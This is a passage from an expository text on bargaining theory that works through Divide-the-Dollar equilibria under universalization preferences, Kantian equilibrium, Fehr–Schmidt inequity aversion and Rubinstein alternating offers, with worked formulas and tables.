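The poorer player's utility is 1 − a. Asking for less only lowers it. Asking for more breaks the deal, so that only the hypothetical payoff counts, and this is highest at a demand for half, where it contributes κ/2. The poorer player therefore stays if:

1 − a ≥ κ/2

An unequal split is an equilibrium if it meets both conditions. If the players' degrees of morality differ, each player's condition uses that player's own κ. The equal split is always an equilibrium, because when the other player asks for half, asking for half maximizes both parts of the utility.

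At κ = 0.25, an unequal split is an equilibrium only if the richer player gets at least 1/1.5 of the dollar, or 66.7 cents, and the poorer player gets at least 12.5 cents. The richer player's equilibrium share is therefore either exactly half or between 66.7 and 87.5 cents. If the players must name whole cents, 43 of the 101 exact splits are equilibria.

As κ rises, the richer player's minimum goes up and so does the poorer player's, until they no longer fit within the same dollar. The last unequal split disappears just after the two conditions meet:

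1/(2(1 − κ)) = 1 − κ/2

Multiplying out gives κ² − 3κ + 1 = 0, and the solution between 0 and 1 is κ = (3 − √5)/2, or about 0.382. At that value, the only unequal split left gives one player about 80.9 cents and the other 19.1. When κ is higher, only the equal split remains. Juan-Bartroli and Karagözoğlu note that existing estimates of κ make a value this high implausible.

The next table shows how large κ has to be before each player would rather ask for 50 cents. A split stops being an equilibrium once κ exceeds the smaller of the two numbers.

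| Split | Richer player leaves above κ = | Poorer player leaves above κ = |
|---|---|---|
| 51:49 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| 60:40 | 0.17 | 0.80 |
| 75:25 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 81:19 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| 90:10 | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| 99:1 | 0.49 | 0.02 |

A 51:49 split stops being an equilibrium at a much lower degree of morality than a 75:25 split, even though it is far more equal. Any demand above one half pays nothing if both players make it, so a player who asks for more than 50 cents gives up the entire hypothetical payoff of 50 cents, no matter how much more they ask for. Asking for 51 cents instead of 50 gains only one actual cent, while asking for 75 gains 25, so it takes a higher degree of morality to outweigh the larger gain.

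At the other end of the table, the poorer player is the one who deviates. Someone who gets 1 cent from a 99:1 split loses only that cent by demanding half, so even a small weight on the 50 cents they would get if both players demanded half makes deviating worthwhile.

A player with κ = 0.1 would therefore turn down 55 cents for 50, but would accept 60. Probably few people have scruples that work like this. The pattern comes from combining the preference with a rule that pays nothing if the demands exceed the total by even a cent. If the amount of money were equally likely to be anything from 80 cents to $1.20, two demands for 50 cents would fit half the time and two demands for 51 would fit 45% of the time. Raising the demand from 50 cents to 51 would then lower the hypothetical payoff only from 25 cents to about 23.

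A universalization preference can also make an unequal split less likely without ruling it out. At κ = 0.25, the 75:25 split is still an equilibrium. Suppose the players are considering only this split and the equal one. A self-interested player would ask for 75 only if the chance that the other asks for 25 is above 67%. With κ = 0.25, that chance must be above 89%, because asking for 75 has a utility of only 56.25 even when it succeeds, while asking for 50 has a sure utility of 50. The other player also becomes less willing to ask for only 25. A self-interested player would do so if the chance of facing a demand for 75 is above 50%, but with κ = 0.25 that chance must be above 67%.

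Harsanyi and Selten's measure of risk, the product of the two players' losses from switching alone, changes in the same direction. The moral preference leaves the product at 1,250 for the equal split but lowers it from 625 to about 78 for 75:25. Mildly moral players who have not yet settled on a convention therefore have a stronger reason than self-interested players to choose the equal split.

### What counts as doing the same

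So far, "the same" has meant the same number of cents. That is natural if nothing distinguishes the two players, but often they have different roles, such as buyer and seller, or row player and column player in the experiment by Van Huyck and colleagues. People can then follow a rule that depends on their role, such as "ask for 60 cents as a column player and 40 as a row player." If both players follow this rule, they are doing the same thing in one sense, and their demands always add up to exactly one dollar.

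Alger and Weibull handle games with different roles by treating them as symmetric in advance. Each person is equally likely to end up in either role and chooses what to do in both before finding out which it will be. Economists call this the ex-ante symmetric version of the game. If one person's rule is to ask for a in role 1 and b in role 2, and the other's is to ask for c in role 1 and d in role 2, the first person's average payoff is:

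½ · π(a, d) + ½ · π(b, c)

If both people follow the rule "ask for a in role 1 and 1 − a in role 2," each averages ½ · a + ½ · (1 − a), which is 50 cents whatever a is. No rule that both follow can give a higher average, since two people cannot share more than a dollar. A rule that gives 99 cents to role 1 and 1 cent to role 2 therefore does as well as one that gives 50 cents to each.

Every such rule is also an equilibrium when both people follow it. If the other person follows the rule, they leave exactly a for role 1 and 1 − a for role 2, so following it earns the most actual money. It also earns the highest possible hypothetical payoff. Because these are the two parts of the utility, neither person can gain by departing from the rule at any κ from 0 to 1. The threshold of 0.382 no longer applies, and the equal split is just one of many equilibrium rules.

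This follows from the definition of the ex-ante symmetric game. The preference no longer penalizes inequality between roles, but it still penalizes waste, because a rule of demanding the whole dollar in both roles would pay nothing if both people followed it.

Van Huyck and colleagues' students often settled into such a rule, but each student kept the same role for the whole session. A row player who got 40 cents round after round did not average 50, and might not be persuaded by the argument that they could have been a column player. The rule passes the fairness test only if people judge it from behind a veil of ignorance, as if they did not yet know which role they would have.

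The calculation also assumes that every extra cent is worth as much as the last. In their slides, Alger and Weibull apply the preference to the dictator game, in which one person decides how to divide money between two people. They assume that extra money is worth less to a person the more they have. People who do not know their role then prefer more equal rules, as a kind of insurance.

Suppose the value of an amount of money is its square root. If both people follow the rule, each gets an average value of 0.71 from an equal division of the dollar, 0.63 from 90:10, and 0.55 from 99:1. Someone with κ = 1 would accept only the equal rule. With κ = 0.5, the effect is modest, since 99:1 is no longer an equilibrium but 90:10 still is.

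Grillo looks for a definition of "the same" that works for people who already know they are in different positions. In his example, two people have incomes of 1 and 3 and can contribute to a shared project. Each person's payoff is the total contribution multiplied by the income that person keeps. If both are self-interested, the person with the lower income contributes nothing and gets a payoff of 1.5, while the other contributes 1.5 and gets 2.25.

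If each player chose the amount they would want both to contribute, the two amounts would differ. If "the same" instead means the same fraction of income, both give half of their income. The total contribution rises to 2, but the payoffs are 1 and 3, so the player with the lower income is worse off than if neither had reasoned morally.

Grillo therefore proposes that two actions count as alike if, together, they give both people equal gains over what they would have had without cooperating. If players in Divide-the-Dollar measure their gains from the zero they get without a deal, two demands that total no more than a dollar are alike only if they are equal, and the equal split is again the best choice.

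But he also shows that universalizing can lead players to any other efficient outcome that benefits them both, if they agree to treat gains in those proportions as equivalent. Suppose both players regard 70 cents for one and 30 for the other as equivalent demands. When the first considers asking for 35 cents, he or she imagines the second asking for 15. Both then do best by scaling these demands up to 70 and 30. Universalizing leads the players to use the whole dollar, but the split depends on which demands they already regard as equivalent.

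### Kantian equilibrium

The economist John Roemer changes the definition of equilibrium rather than the players' preferences, so his players may care only about their own money. In what he calls a Kantian equilibrium, no player would want everyone to change their actions in the same way. In the most common version, the change multiplies everyone's action by the same number.

Roemer (2018) presents the idea as an answer to free riding and the tragedy of the commons, two failures of Nash equilibrium. Free riders contribute too little to something that benefits everyone, and in the tragedy of the commons, people take too much from a shared resource such as a fishery. A fisher who considers only their own catch may want to increase it by 10% even when the stock is already too low, but may not want everyone to do the same. Sloev and Lianos (2026) note in *Moral Geometry* that under mild conditions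 this kind of equilibrium is efficient, so nobody could do better without making someone else worse off.

In Divide-the-Dollar, efficiency alone doesn't single out the equal split. Suppose the players demand 99 cents and 1 cent. If both demands grew by the same factor, they would exceed the dollar and both players would get nothing. If both shrank by the same factor, both players would get less. Neither player would want either change, so this split is a Kantian equilibrium. The same reasoning applies to every other split that adds up to exactly a dollar. The poorer player would like a larger share at the other's expense, but multiplying both demands by the same number never achieves that.

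Juan-Bartroli and Karagözoğlu reach the same conclusion about exact splits. In the working-paper version of their article, they also list both players demanding the whole dollar as a Kantian equilibrium, which appears to be a mistake. By their own definition, a pair of demands qualifies only if neither player would want to multiply both demands by a common factor. Halving both demands would give each player 50 cents instead of nothing.

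The definition does allow a different wasteful outcome, in which both players demand nothing. Multiplying both demands by the same factor leaves them at zero, so neither player would gain from it.

Both of these cases depend on measuring what the players ask for. Suppose they instead measure how much of the dollar each leaves for the other. If both demand everything, each leaves zero, and multiplying zero by a common factor changes nothing, so this pair of demands becomes a Kantian equilibrium. The pair in which both demand nothing is no longer an equilibrium, because each player leaves a dollar and both would gain by halving that amount. Sloev and Lianos study this dependence on measurement in other games, where the choice of units can affect who earns more. In Divide-the-Dollar, the exact splits remain Kantian equilibria under either measure.

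The choice of common change makes a larger difference. Besides multiplication, Roemer allows players to consider adding the same amount to everyone's action. Istrate uses a more general definition that also covers replacing everyone's action with the same new one. Applied to Divide-the-Dollar, the three versions give these results:

| Change that each player imagines | Pairs of demands that nobody wants to change |
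|---|---|
| Multiply both demands by the same number | Every exact split, and both demanding nothing |
| Add the same amount to both demands, or subtract it | Every exact split |
| Replace both demands with the same new demand | The equal split only |

In the last version, the player who gets 30 cents in a 70:30 split would prefer that both ask for half, because each would then get 50 cents. In the first two versions, the players consider only changes that keep the existing difference or ratio between their demands, so they never compare an unequal split with an equal one.

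A change in the rules can also bring back the equal split. In *Kantian equilibria of a class of Nash bargaining games*, Dizarlar and Karagözoğlu (2023) study a version in which the deal still goes ahead when the players together demand more than the total. A fixed rule then divides the money between them, as a court divides a bankrupt company's assets among its creditors, and the outcome depends on which division rule is used.

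If the rule divides the dollar in proportion to the demands, raising both demands by a fifth, from 70 and 30 cents to 84 and 36, leaves the division unchanged. The same is true of any proportional change, so neither player can gain from one, and any division can be a Kantian equilibrium.

Now suppose the rule takes half of the excess from each player. Demands of 84 and 36 exceed the dollar by 20 cents, so each player loses 10, and they end up with 74 and 26. The player who started with 70 would want both demands to grow, so 70:30 is no longer an equilibrium. Dizarlar and Karagözoğlu prove that only equal division can occur in a Kantian equilibrium if the rule treats equal demands equally and almost never divides the money in proportion to the demands.

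## A self-interested player against a moral one

A self-interested player may do better or worse against a moral opponent than against another self-interested one. A moral player here is one with a universalization preference (κ > 0). Such a player turns down very small shares, which limits how much the opponent can get, but is also reluctant to ask for more than half, which protects the opponent. If players can't tell which type they are facing, they may waste much of the money.

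### When each player knows the other's type

Let player 1 be self-interested and player 2 moral. Player 1 is always willing to ask for exactly what player 2 leaves, even a single cent. An exact split is therefore an equilibrium whenever player 2 is also willing to ask for exactly what player 1 leaves.

Juan-Bartroli and Karagözoğlu show that a moral player's best response is always one of two demands: whatever the other player leaves, which brings in the most money, or half, which has the highest hypothetical payoff. If player 2 has κ = 0.25, the best responses are:

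| Player 1 asks for | Player 2's best response |
|---|---|
| Less than 33.3 cents | Everything player 1 leaves |
| 33.3 to 50 cents | 50 cents |
| 50 to 87.5 cents | Everything player 1 leaves |
| More than 87.5 cents | 50 cents |

Suppose player 1 asks for 90 cents. Player 2 gets a utility of 10 from asking for the remaining 10 cents, but 12.5 from asking for 50, even though that breaks the deal. Player 2 therefore asks for 50, so player 1 cannot get 90 cents in equilibrium.

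If player 1 asks for only 40, player 2 gets a utility of 0.75 × 60 = 45 from asking for the other 60, but 50 from asking for 50. Player 2 therefore asks for 50, which leaves ten cents unclaimed, and player 1 can do better by asking for 50 too. If player 1 asks for 30, however, player 2 asks for the remaining 70 despite having scruples, because the utility of 0.75 × 70 = 52.5 is greater than 50.

In equilibrium, then, player 1 gets either between 50 and 87.5 cents or no more than 33.3. If the players must name whole cents, 72 of the 101 exact splits are equilibria, compared with 43 when both players have κ = 0.25. For any κ between 0 and 1, player 1's share x1 must meet one of these conditions:

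½ ≤ x1 ≤ 1 − κ/2

0 ≤ x1 ≤ 1 − 1/(2(1 − κ))

The upper limit in the first line exists because player 2 refuses to accept too little. The limit in the second exists because player 2 asks for more than half only if the gain is large enough. When κ is above 0.5, no gain is large enough. At κ = 0.6, even the whole dollar gives player 2 a utility of 40, while half gives 50. For this κ, player 1 gets between 50 and 70 cents.

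| Player 2's κ | Player 1's possible shares, in cents |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 100 |
| 0.1 | 0 to 44.4, or 50 to 95 |
| 0.25 | 0 to 33.3, or 50 to 87.5 |
| 0.4 | 0 to 16.7, or 50 to 80 |
| 0.6 | 50 to 70 |
| 1 | 50 |

As κ rises, player 1's largest possible share falls steadily. Player 1's smallest possible share stays at zero until κ passes 0.5, then jumps to 50 cents. Player 2's smallest possible share is κ/2, so it rises with stronger morality, but once κ passes 0.5, player 2 can no longer get more than half.

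When both players are equally moral, the equal split is the only equilibrium once κ is above about 0.382. When only player 2 is moral, some unequal splits remain equilibria at every κ below 1, because the self-interested player 1 has no moral objection to asking for more than half. Even at κ = 0.9, player 1 could get 55 cents.

However, one moral player is enough to rule out the equilibrium in which both players demand the whole dollar and get nothing. Rivero-Wildemauwe (2025), in *Trade among moral agents with information asymmetries*, finds a similar result for buyers and sellers. In that model, the seller names a price and the buyer names a maximum price, and they trade at the seller's price if the buyer's maximum is at least as high. As in Alger and Weibull's ex-ante symmetric games, each person plans for both roles in advance.

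Suppose an item costs the seller $20 to provide and is worth $80 to the buyer. If both people plan to charge $90 as a seller and pay at most $10 as a buyer, they never trade. Neither can gain by changing plans alone, because any deal the other would accept loses them money. But a moral player would rather plan on $50 in both roles, because two people with that plan would trade. Switching alone costs the player nothing, since the other person's plan still prevents any trade. Even a very small degree of morality κ therefore removes this equilibrium.

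### Which opponent is better

If a self-interested person could choose an opponent, the choice would depend on which equilibrium they expected. Someone who expected the best possible outcome would choose another self-interested player, and someone who feared the worst would choose a player with κ above 0.5. Juan-Bartroli and Karagözoğlu conclude that a definite answer requires further assumptions about which equilibrium the players reach, and they leave the question to future experiments.

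If we crudely assume that every exact split in the equilibrium set is equally likely, a self-interested player averages 50 cents against another self-interested player, 44 against someone with κ = 0.25, and 60 against someone with κ = 0.6. The average is lowest against the mildly moral opponent because κ = 0.25 rules out the self-interested player's largest shares but none of the smallest. Torsell finds a similar pattern in simulations of repeated bargaining. A self-interested player earns 228 units against another self-interested player, 223 against a weakly inequity-averse one, and 235 against a strongly inequity-averse one.

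A mildly moral opponent looks better for the self-interested player under a different assumption. Suppose both players expect a 70:30 split but do not know who will get the 70. A self-interested player should ask for 70 if the chance that the other asks for 30 is above 43%. For a player with κ = 0.25, that chance must be above 57%, because getting 70 has a utility of only 52.5. The moral player is therefore more likely to ask for 30.

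Harsanyi and Selten's risk-dominance criterion also favors the split that gives the self-interested player 70 cents. The product of the players' losses from deviating is 40 × 30 = 1,200 at that split, but only 30 × 22.5 = 675 at the split that gives the moral player 70 cents. But if the equal split is also an option, it risk-dominates both.

### When types are private

Two strangers who bargain may not know whether the other is moral or self-interested. Juan-Bartroli and Karagözoğlu model this with a large population in which a share p of people are self-interested and the rest all have the same κ above zero. Two people meet at random, and each knows p and κ but not the other's type.

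The analysis covers symmetric Bayesian Nash equilibria in pure strategies, in which all players of the same type make the same demand and no one randomizes. Everyone asking for half is always such an equilibrium.

In any other equilibrium of this kind, the two types' demands must add up to exactly a dollar. If they added up to less, players with the lower demand could ask for slightly more and still always get a deal. If they added up to more, at least one type would ask for more than half and never get a deal, so its players could do better by asking for less. One type therefore asks for a larger share, h, and the other for 1 − h. Players who ask for 1 − h always get a deal, while those who ask for h get one only against the other type.

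Juan-Bartroli and Karagözoğlu's Proposition 3 is that the more moral type never makes the larger demand. To see why, suppose moral people ask for h and self-interested people ask for 1 − h. Asking for h succeeds only against a self-interested person, so it earns ph on average. Self-interested people will stick to the smaller demand only if:

1 − h ≥ ph

Moral people value the larger demand at only (1 − κ)ph, because its hypothetical payoff is zero. They will stick to it only if:

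(1 − κ)ph ≥ 1 − h

The two conditions cannot both hold when κ is above zero. If moral people think the larger demand is worth the risk, self-interested people will too.

Proposition 4 covers the opposite case, in which self-interested people ask for a larger share, s0, and moral people ask for 1 − s0. Self-interested people get s0 only when they meet a moral person, so they average (1 − p)s0. They could instead get 1 − s0 every time by making the smaller demand. They stay if:

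(1 − p)s0 ≥ 1 − s0, or s0 ≥ 1/(2 − p)

Moral people always get 1 − s0. If they asked for half instead, they would get a deal only with other moral people, but their hypothetical payoff would rise to ½. They prefer the smaller demand to half if:

1 − s0 ≥ ½(1 − κ)(1 − p) + ½κ, or s0 ≤ ½ + ½p(1 − κ)

According to the proposition, any s0 between these two limits is an equilibrium. If κ is above 0.5, or if p is above (1 − 2κ)/(1 − κ), the limits rule out any unequal equilibrium, so everyone asks for half.

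### A worked example

Suppose half the population is self-interested and the other half has κ = 0.25. The lower limit on the self-interested demand is 1/1.5 of a dollar, or 66.7 cents, and the upper limit is 68.75 cents. In one equilibrium, self-interested people ask for 68 cents and moral people ask for 32. The table shows what each type can expect from different demands in that equilibrium, in cents.

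| Demand | Self-interested person's average payoff | Moral person's utility |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 32 | 32 |
| 50 | 25 | 31.25 |
| 68 | 34 | 25.5 |
| More than 68 | 0 | 0 |

No other demand does better. Anyone asking for less than 32 could ask for 32 without losing a deal. A demand above 32 and up to 68 succeeds only against moral people, so a self-interested person who gives up a certain 32 may as well ask for 68. A moral person also considers asking for only 50, because any higher demand has a hypothetical payoff of zero.

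The moral person's choice between 32 and 50 cents is close. Compared with asking for 32, asking for 50 gains 18 cents when the other person is moral and loses 32 when the other person is self-interested, for an average loss of 7 cents. The hypothetical payoff rises by 18 cents. With κ = 0.25, the average loss counts for 5.25 cents and the hypothetical gain for 4.5, so the moral person stays at 32. If κ were above 0.28, they would ask for 50.

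Each type is doing the best it can, but much of the money goes to waste:

| Who meets | Chance | What they receive | Money lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two self-interested people | 25% | Nothing | 100 cents |
| One of each type | 50% | 68 and 32 cents | None |
| Two moral people | 25% | 32 cents each | 36 cents |

On average, 34 cents of every dollar are lost. Self-interested players average 34 cents, only slightly more than the 32 cents moral players average. Both would get 50 cents if everyone asked for half.

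Moral preferences can prevent the losses that private information causes. In one version of Rivero-Wildemauwe's trade model, only the buyer knows how much they value the item. A self-interested seller may set a price that only high-value buyers will pay, even though every buyer values the item at more than its cost. If the buyer and seller have the same κ, strictly between 0 and 1, the seller serves all buyers in every pure-strategy equilibrium.

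The difference arises mainly because people must give up more to act on a moral concern in Divide-the-Dollar than in the trade model. In the trade model, they can remove the waste from their own plans while giving up little or nothing. In Divide-the-Dollar, a moral person who asks for 50 cents instead of 32 loses every deal with a self-interested person, so a small κ is not enough.

The proof of Proposition 4 also overlooks one alternative, which is for moral people to copy the self-interested and ask for s0. This makes no difference in the example, where asking for 68 has a utility of only 25.5. But if κ were 0.1, the proposition would allow self-interested people to ask for as much as 72.5 cents. Suppose they asked for 72. A moral person would get a utility of 28 from asking for 28, but 0.9 × 0.5 × 72 = 32.4 from asking for 72. Ruling out this alternative requires a further condition:

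s0 ≤ 1/(1 + (1 − κ)(1 − p))

At κ = 0.1 and p = 0.5, this lowers the upper limit to about 69 cents. As κ approaches zero, the two types become almost identical, and the range shrinks to the single value 1/(2 − p).

### How the mix of types matters

The next table keeps κ at 0.25 and varies the share of self-interested people. It shows the unequal equilibria where they exist.

| Self-interested share of the population | What self-interested people ask for | Average loss per dollar |
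|---|---|---|
| 10% | 52.6 to 53.8 cents | 5 to 7 cents |
| 25% | 57.1 to 59.4 cents | 14 to 17 cents |
| 50% | 66.7 to 68.8 cents | 33 to 34 cents |
| Two thirds | 75 cents | 50 cents |
| More than two thirds | 50 cents only | None |

As self-interested people become more common, they meet one another more often, and they get nothing when they do. To make up for this, they have to demand a larger share. Moral people then have to accept less, until they would rather ask for half.

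At the lower limit, 1/(2 − p), both types earn the same. The population then matches one of the stable unequal populations that Alexander and Skyrms call "pitfalls" on the way to justice. In their model, people's demands depend on whom they have copied, whereas in Juan-Bartroli and Karagözoğlu's model, scruples determine who demands less.

Above the lower limit, self-interested people earn slightly more. If people copied the higher earners while the demands stayed at 68 and 32, the self-interested share would grow from 50% to about 53%. Both types would then average 32 cents.

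The equal division in the last row of the table, where the population is mostly self-interested, follows from the requirement that everyone of the same type make the same definite demand, and may not hold without it. Under this requirement, most people in such a population meet someone making the same demand as themselves, so a demand for more than half rarely succeeds.

If people can choose at random, money is wasted again. Suppose 80% of the population is self-interested, and each of them asks for two thirds of the dollar with probability 5/8 and for one third otherwise. Moral people, still with κ = 0.25, always ask for one third, so half of all demands are for two thirds. A self-interested person averages 33.3 cents from either demand and would average 25 by asking for half. A moral person gets a utility of 33.3 from asking for a third and would get 31.25 from asking for half. Nobody can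 gain by changing their demand, and a third of the money is lost on average.

People could also avoid the waste without dividing equally if they used something other than their type to decide who should get more. In Van Huyck and colleagues' experiment, players sometimes used the labels "row" and "column" this way. Suppose everyone expects column players to ask for 70 cents and row players for 30. A 70:30 split is an equilibrium whether neither, one or both of the players have κ = 0.25, so nobody has a reason to change. Every pair uses the whole dollar, even though nobody knows anyone else's type.

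All these equilibria assume that people correctly predict how often others make each demand. Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2025), in *Social preferences or moral concerns*, drop this assumption for the ultimatum game, in which one person proposes a division and the other accepts or rejects it. They argue that people who meet only once and anonymously have difficulty accurately predicting what others will do.

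In the worked example, even a modest error about how many others ask for 32 cents would matter. Self-interested people will ask for 68 cents only if they think at least 47% of others ask for 32, and moral people will ask for 32 only if they think at most 52% do. A moral person who thought 60% did would ask for half, and would get nothing when paired with a self-interested person asking for 68.

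## Two players who dislike unequal outcomes

A player with a universalization preference may object to asking for 51 cents even though the split would be almost equal. A player with inequity aversion cares only about what each person ends up with, and so objects most to the splits furthest from equal. If both players dislike inequality, very unequal splits stop being equilibria, but splits close enough to 50:50 always remain. Envy in the player who gets less removes the very unequal splits, while guilt in the player who gets more has no effect on them. Envy also creates new equilibria in which both players ask for too much and get nothing.

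### Envy and guilt in the utility function

The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed the standard formula for inequity aversion in 1999. With two players, player 1's utility is:

u1 = π1 − α · max(π2 − π1, 0) − β · max(π1 − π2, 0)

Here π1 and π2 are the two players' material payoffs. Each cent of the gap between them lowers player 1's utility by α cents if player 1 is behind and by β cents if player 1 is ahead. When both get the same amount, utility equals payoff, so a failed deal, which leaves both with nothing, has a utility of zero.

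In a 70:30 split between two players with α = 0.5 and β = 0.25, the gap is 40 cents. The richer player's utility is 70 − 0.25 × 40 = 60, and the poorer player's is 30 − 0.5 × 40 = 10.

Fehr and Schmidt assume that people mind being behind at least as much as being ahead, so α is at least as large as β. They also assume that β is below 1. Someone with a β above 1 would throw away a dollar to be a dollar less ahead.

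### Which exact splits survive

Demands that leave money unclaimed cannot be an equilibrium. A player who is behind could ask for a little more, which would earn them money and narrow the gap. A player who is ahead could also gain, because an extra cent widens the gap by one cent and so adds only β cents of guilt.

Now suppose the demands add up to exactly a dollar and the poorer player gets m. The other player gets 1 − m, so the gap is 1 − 2m. The poorer player would only fall further behind by asking for less. Asking for more breaks the deal and gives a utility of zero. The poorer player therefore stays if:

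m − α(1 − 2m) ≥ 0, or m ≥ α/(1 + 2α)

The poorer player must get at least 25 cents when α = 0.5 and at least a third of the dollar when α = 1. The minimum keeps rising with α but never reaches half, so no amount of envy rules out every unequal split.

The richer player never gains by changing their demand. As with an altruist, a guilty player's asking for less doesn't give the other player more. Asking for 60 cents instead of 70 gives up ten cents to narrow the gap by ten cents, which is worth only 10β cents to the richer player. Asking for more breaks the deal and leaves both players with nothing, while even the most unequal split, in which the richer player gets the whole dollar, is worth 1 − β dollars to that player, which is more than zero.

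The next table shows how strong each preference must be to remove a split. The two scales measure different things, so only the order can be compared between them.

| Split | Envy removes it above α = | Universalization removes it above κ = |
|---|---|---|
| 51:49 | 24.5 | 0.02 |
| 60:40 | 2 | 0.17 |
| 75:25 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| 90:10 | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| 99:1 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

As envy grows, it eliminates the most unequal equilibrium splits first, starting with 99:1 and ending with 51:49. A universalization preference eliminates 51:49 almost immediately. An experiment could use this difference to tell the two motives apart. If pairs often settle on 55:45 but never on 85:15, inequity aversion is the better explanation. If they split either equally or about 75:25, with little in between, a moderate universalization preference fits better.

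In the working-paper version of their article, which has the same date as the published one, Juan-Bartroli and Karagözoğlu write that the equal split is the only one that remains an equilibrium when α and β are equal and above ½. This conflicts with the conditions they derive, which match those above. With α = β = 0.6, the poorer player in a 70:30 split has a utility of 30 − 24 = 6 and the richer player 70 − 24 = 46. Either would lose by breaking the deal, so 70:30 is still an equilibrium.

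In Divide-the-Dollar, a player who asks for less leaves that money unclaimed and cannot pass it to the other player. A threshold of ½ would be correct in a game where the richer player could hand money over. Giving the other player 10 cents would narrow the gap by 20 cents, which is worth 20β cents to the giver, so anyone with β above ½ would do it.

### When only one player is envious

Envy helps a player against a self-interested opponent, as long as the two reach a deal. If player 2 has α = 1 and player 1 cares only about money, player 2 can get anywhere from 33 cents to the whole dollar in equilibria that split the dollar exactly, which leaves player 1 with at most 67 cents.

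Unlike a universalization preference, envy protects its holder from very small shares without making the holder reluctant to take a large one. If we again assume that every surviving split is equally likely, a self-interested player averages 33 cents against an envious player with α = 1, compared with 60 cents against a moral player with κ = 0.6.

### Agreeing on nothing

Suppose both players have α = 0.5 and both ask for 80 cents. The deal fails, and each gets nothing, for a utility of 0. Either player could make the deal succeed by asking for 20 cents instead, but would then be 60 cents behind, with a utility of 20 − 0.5 × 60 = −10. So neither player changes the demand.

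More generally, if the other player asks for some share x above half, the best way to rescue the deal is to ask for 1 − x. This is not worth doing if:

(1 − x) − α(2x − 1) ≤ 0, or x ≥ (1 + α)/(1 + 2α)

A pair of demands is a disagreement equilibrium when both demands reach a limit equal to one minus the smallest share that an envious player accepts. If the players have different values of α, each player's demand must reach the limit set by the other's α. Guilt again does not affect these limits.

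| α of both players | Least the poorer player accepts, in cents | Exact splits left, in whole cents | Disagreement equilibrium if both ask for at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 101 | 100 cents |
| 0.25 | 16.7 | 67 | 83.3 cents |
| 0.5 | 25 | 51 | 75 cents |
| 1 | 33.3 | 33 | 66.7 cents |
| 2 | 40 | 21 | 60 cents |
| 4 | 44.4 | 11 | 55.6 cents |

Self-interested players have only one equilibrium without an agreement, in which both demand the whole dollar. A universalization preference removes this equilibrium, while envy creates a range of them. Envy makes the remaining equilibrium agreements more equal, but it also makes it easier for the players to end up without one.

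People who know each other to be envious may not get stuck this way. With α = 0.5, asking for 20 cents is never better than asking for 40. If the other player asks for 60 or less, either demand succeeds, so 40 is better. If the other asks for between 60 and 80, asking for 40 breaks the deal, but that is better than getting 20 cents, because the envy would outweigh the money. If the other asks for more than 80, either demand fails.

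By the same argument, a sensible player with α = 0.5 never asks for less than 25 cents. An opponent who knows this gains nothing by asking for more than 75, because asking for half is at least as good and might succeed. The disagreement equilibria therefore disappear, except for the borderline case in which both ask for exactly 75. But if the opponent might be self-interested and willing to settle for 20 cents, asking for 80 could be worthwhile, and two players who both take that chance will get nothing.

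### Altruism

When players are altruistic, every exact split is still an equilibrium, and altruism creates no disagreement equilibria. Let θ, above 0 and at most 1, be the weight an altruist gives to the other player's money. If the other player asks for x, an altruist who asks for the rest gets a utility of (1 − x) + θx, which is always better than a failed deal.

Altruism can still affect which split the players reach, and may leave the altruist worse off. Suppose the players are considering 70:30 and the equal split. As before, a self-interested player settles for 30 cents once the chance that the other asks for 70 is above 40%. An altruist with θ = ½ settles for 30 once that chance is above 24%, because the other player would also lose 70 cents if they failed to agree. A player with α = 0.5 keeps asking for 50 cents until the chance is above 75%.

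### Taking turns

All these results depend on each player making one demand, simultaneously. In 1982 the economist Ariel Rubinstein analyzed a different procedure, in which two players take turns proposing a division until one accepts. A deal reached one round later is worth a fraction δ of the same deal now. Two self-interested players agree immediately, and the first proposer gets 1/(1 + δ) of the dollar. If each round of delay halves the value of a deal, that share is two thirds.

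Kohler and Schlag (2017), in *Inequality aversion causes equal or unequal division in alternating-offer bargaining*, work out what happens when both players have the same α and β. Suppose first that β is below ½, and let x be the proposer's share. The proposer's utility is x − β(2x − 1), and the responder's is (1 − x) − α(2x − 1). A responder who refuses becomes the proposer in the next round and can get the proposer's utility then, reduced by δ. The proposer therefore offers just enough to make accepting as good as waiting:

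(1 − x) − α(2x − 1) = δ[x − β(2x − 1)]

Solving for x gives the first proposer's share:

x = (1 + α − δβ)/(1 + 2α + δ(1 − 2β))

With δ = ½, the formula gives these divisions:

| Envy (α) | Guilt (β) | First proposer's share, in cents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 66.7 |
| 1 | 0 | 57.1 |
| 0 | 0.4 | 72.7 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 66.7 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 58.1 |
| Any | Above 0.5 | 50 |

Envy makes the division more equal because the responder is more willing to refuse a small share. Mild guilt makes it less equal. A responder who refuses gets to propose next and take the larger share, but guilt makes that share less enjoyable. This weakens the threat to refuse, so the proposer can offer less.

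Guilt above ½ has the opposite effect. When the proposer gives up a cent, the other player now receives it, so a proposer this guilty prefers to keep giving until the shares are equal. Both players then want the same division and agree on it immediately.

The division is more unequal than Rubinstein's only if α is smaller than δβ. Fehr and Schmidt's assumption that envy is at least as strong as guilt excludes this, so in their version, inequity aversion always moves the division toward equality. Kohler and Schlag note that other researchers relax the assumption to allow for people who also care about others' welfare.

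These effects are all small when the players can reply quickly, because taking turns already brings patient players close to an equal split, whatever they feel about inequality. At δ = 0.95, self-interested players divide the dollar 51:49. Envy of α = 1 lowers the first proposer's share by less than a cent, and guilt of β = 0.4 raises it by about a cent.

It also removes the disagreement equilibria, at least when the players know each other's preferences, because each proposer can make an offer that the other will accept. When people have private information, deals can still fail. Kohler and Schlag cite a study by Rasch, Wambach and Wiener of buyers and sellers who submit prices at the same time, in which very strong envy can prevent trade, while more guilt may help it.

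### Learning to divide

People who bargain repeatedly can also learn what to expect from each other. Torsell simulates this with pairs who divide ten units 50 times, with each player asking for 2.5, 5 or 7.5 units each time. Some players are self-interested. The others lose a quarter of a unit of utility for each unit of difference between the two payoffs, whether they are ahead or behind. If two such players divide the units 7.5 to 2.5, the player with more has a utility of 6.25 and the other has 1.25.

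Both utilities are positive, so this aversion is too weak to remove any equilibrium. Every pairing of the two types has the same three equilibria as a pair of self-interested players. Any difference in how well the types do must come from how they reach an equilibrium.

The players learn by a method that economists call fictitious play:

1. Each player starts with random weights on the three demands the other might make. The weights, as fractions of their total, are the chances the player assigns to each.
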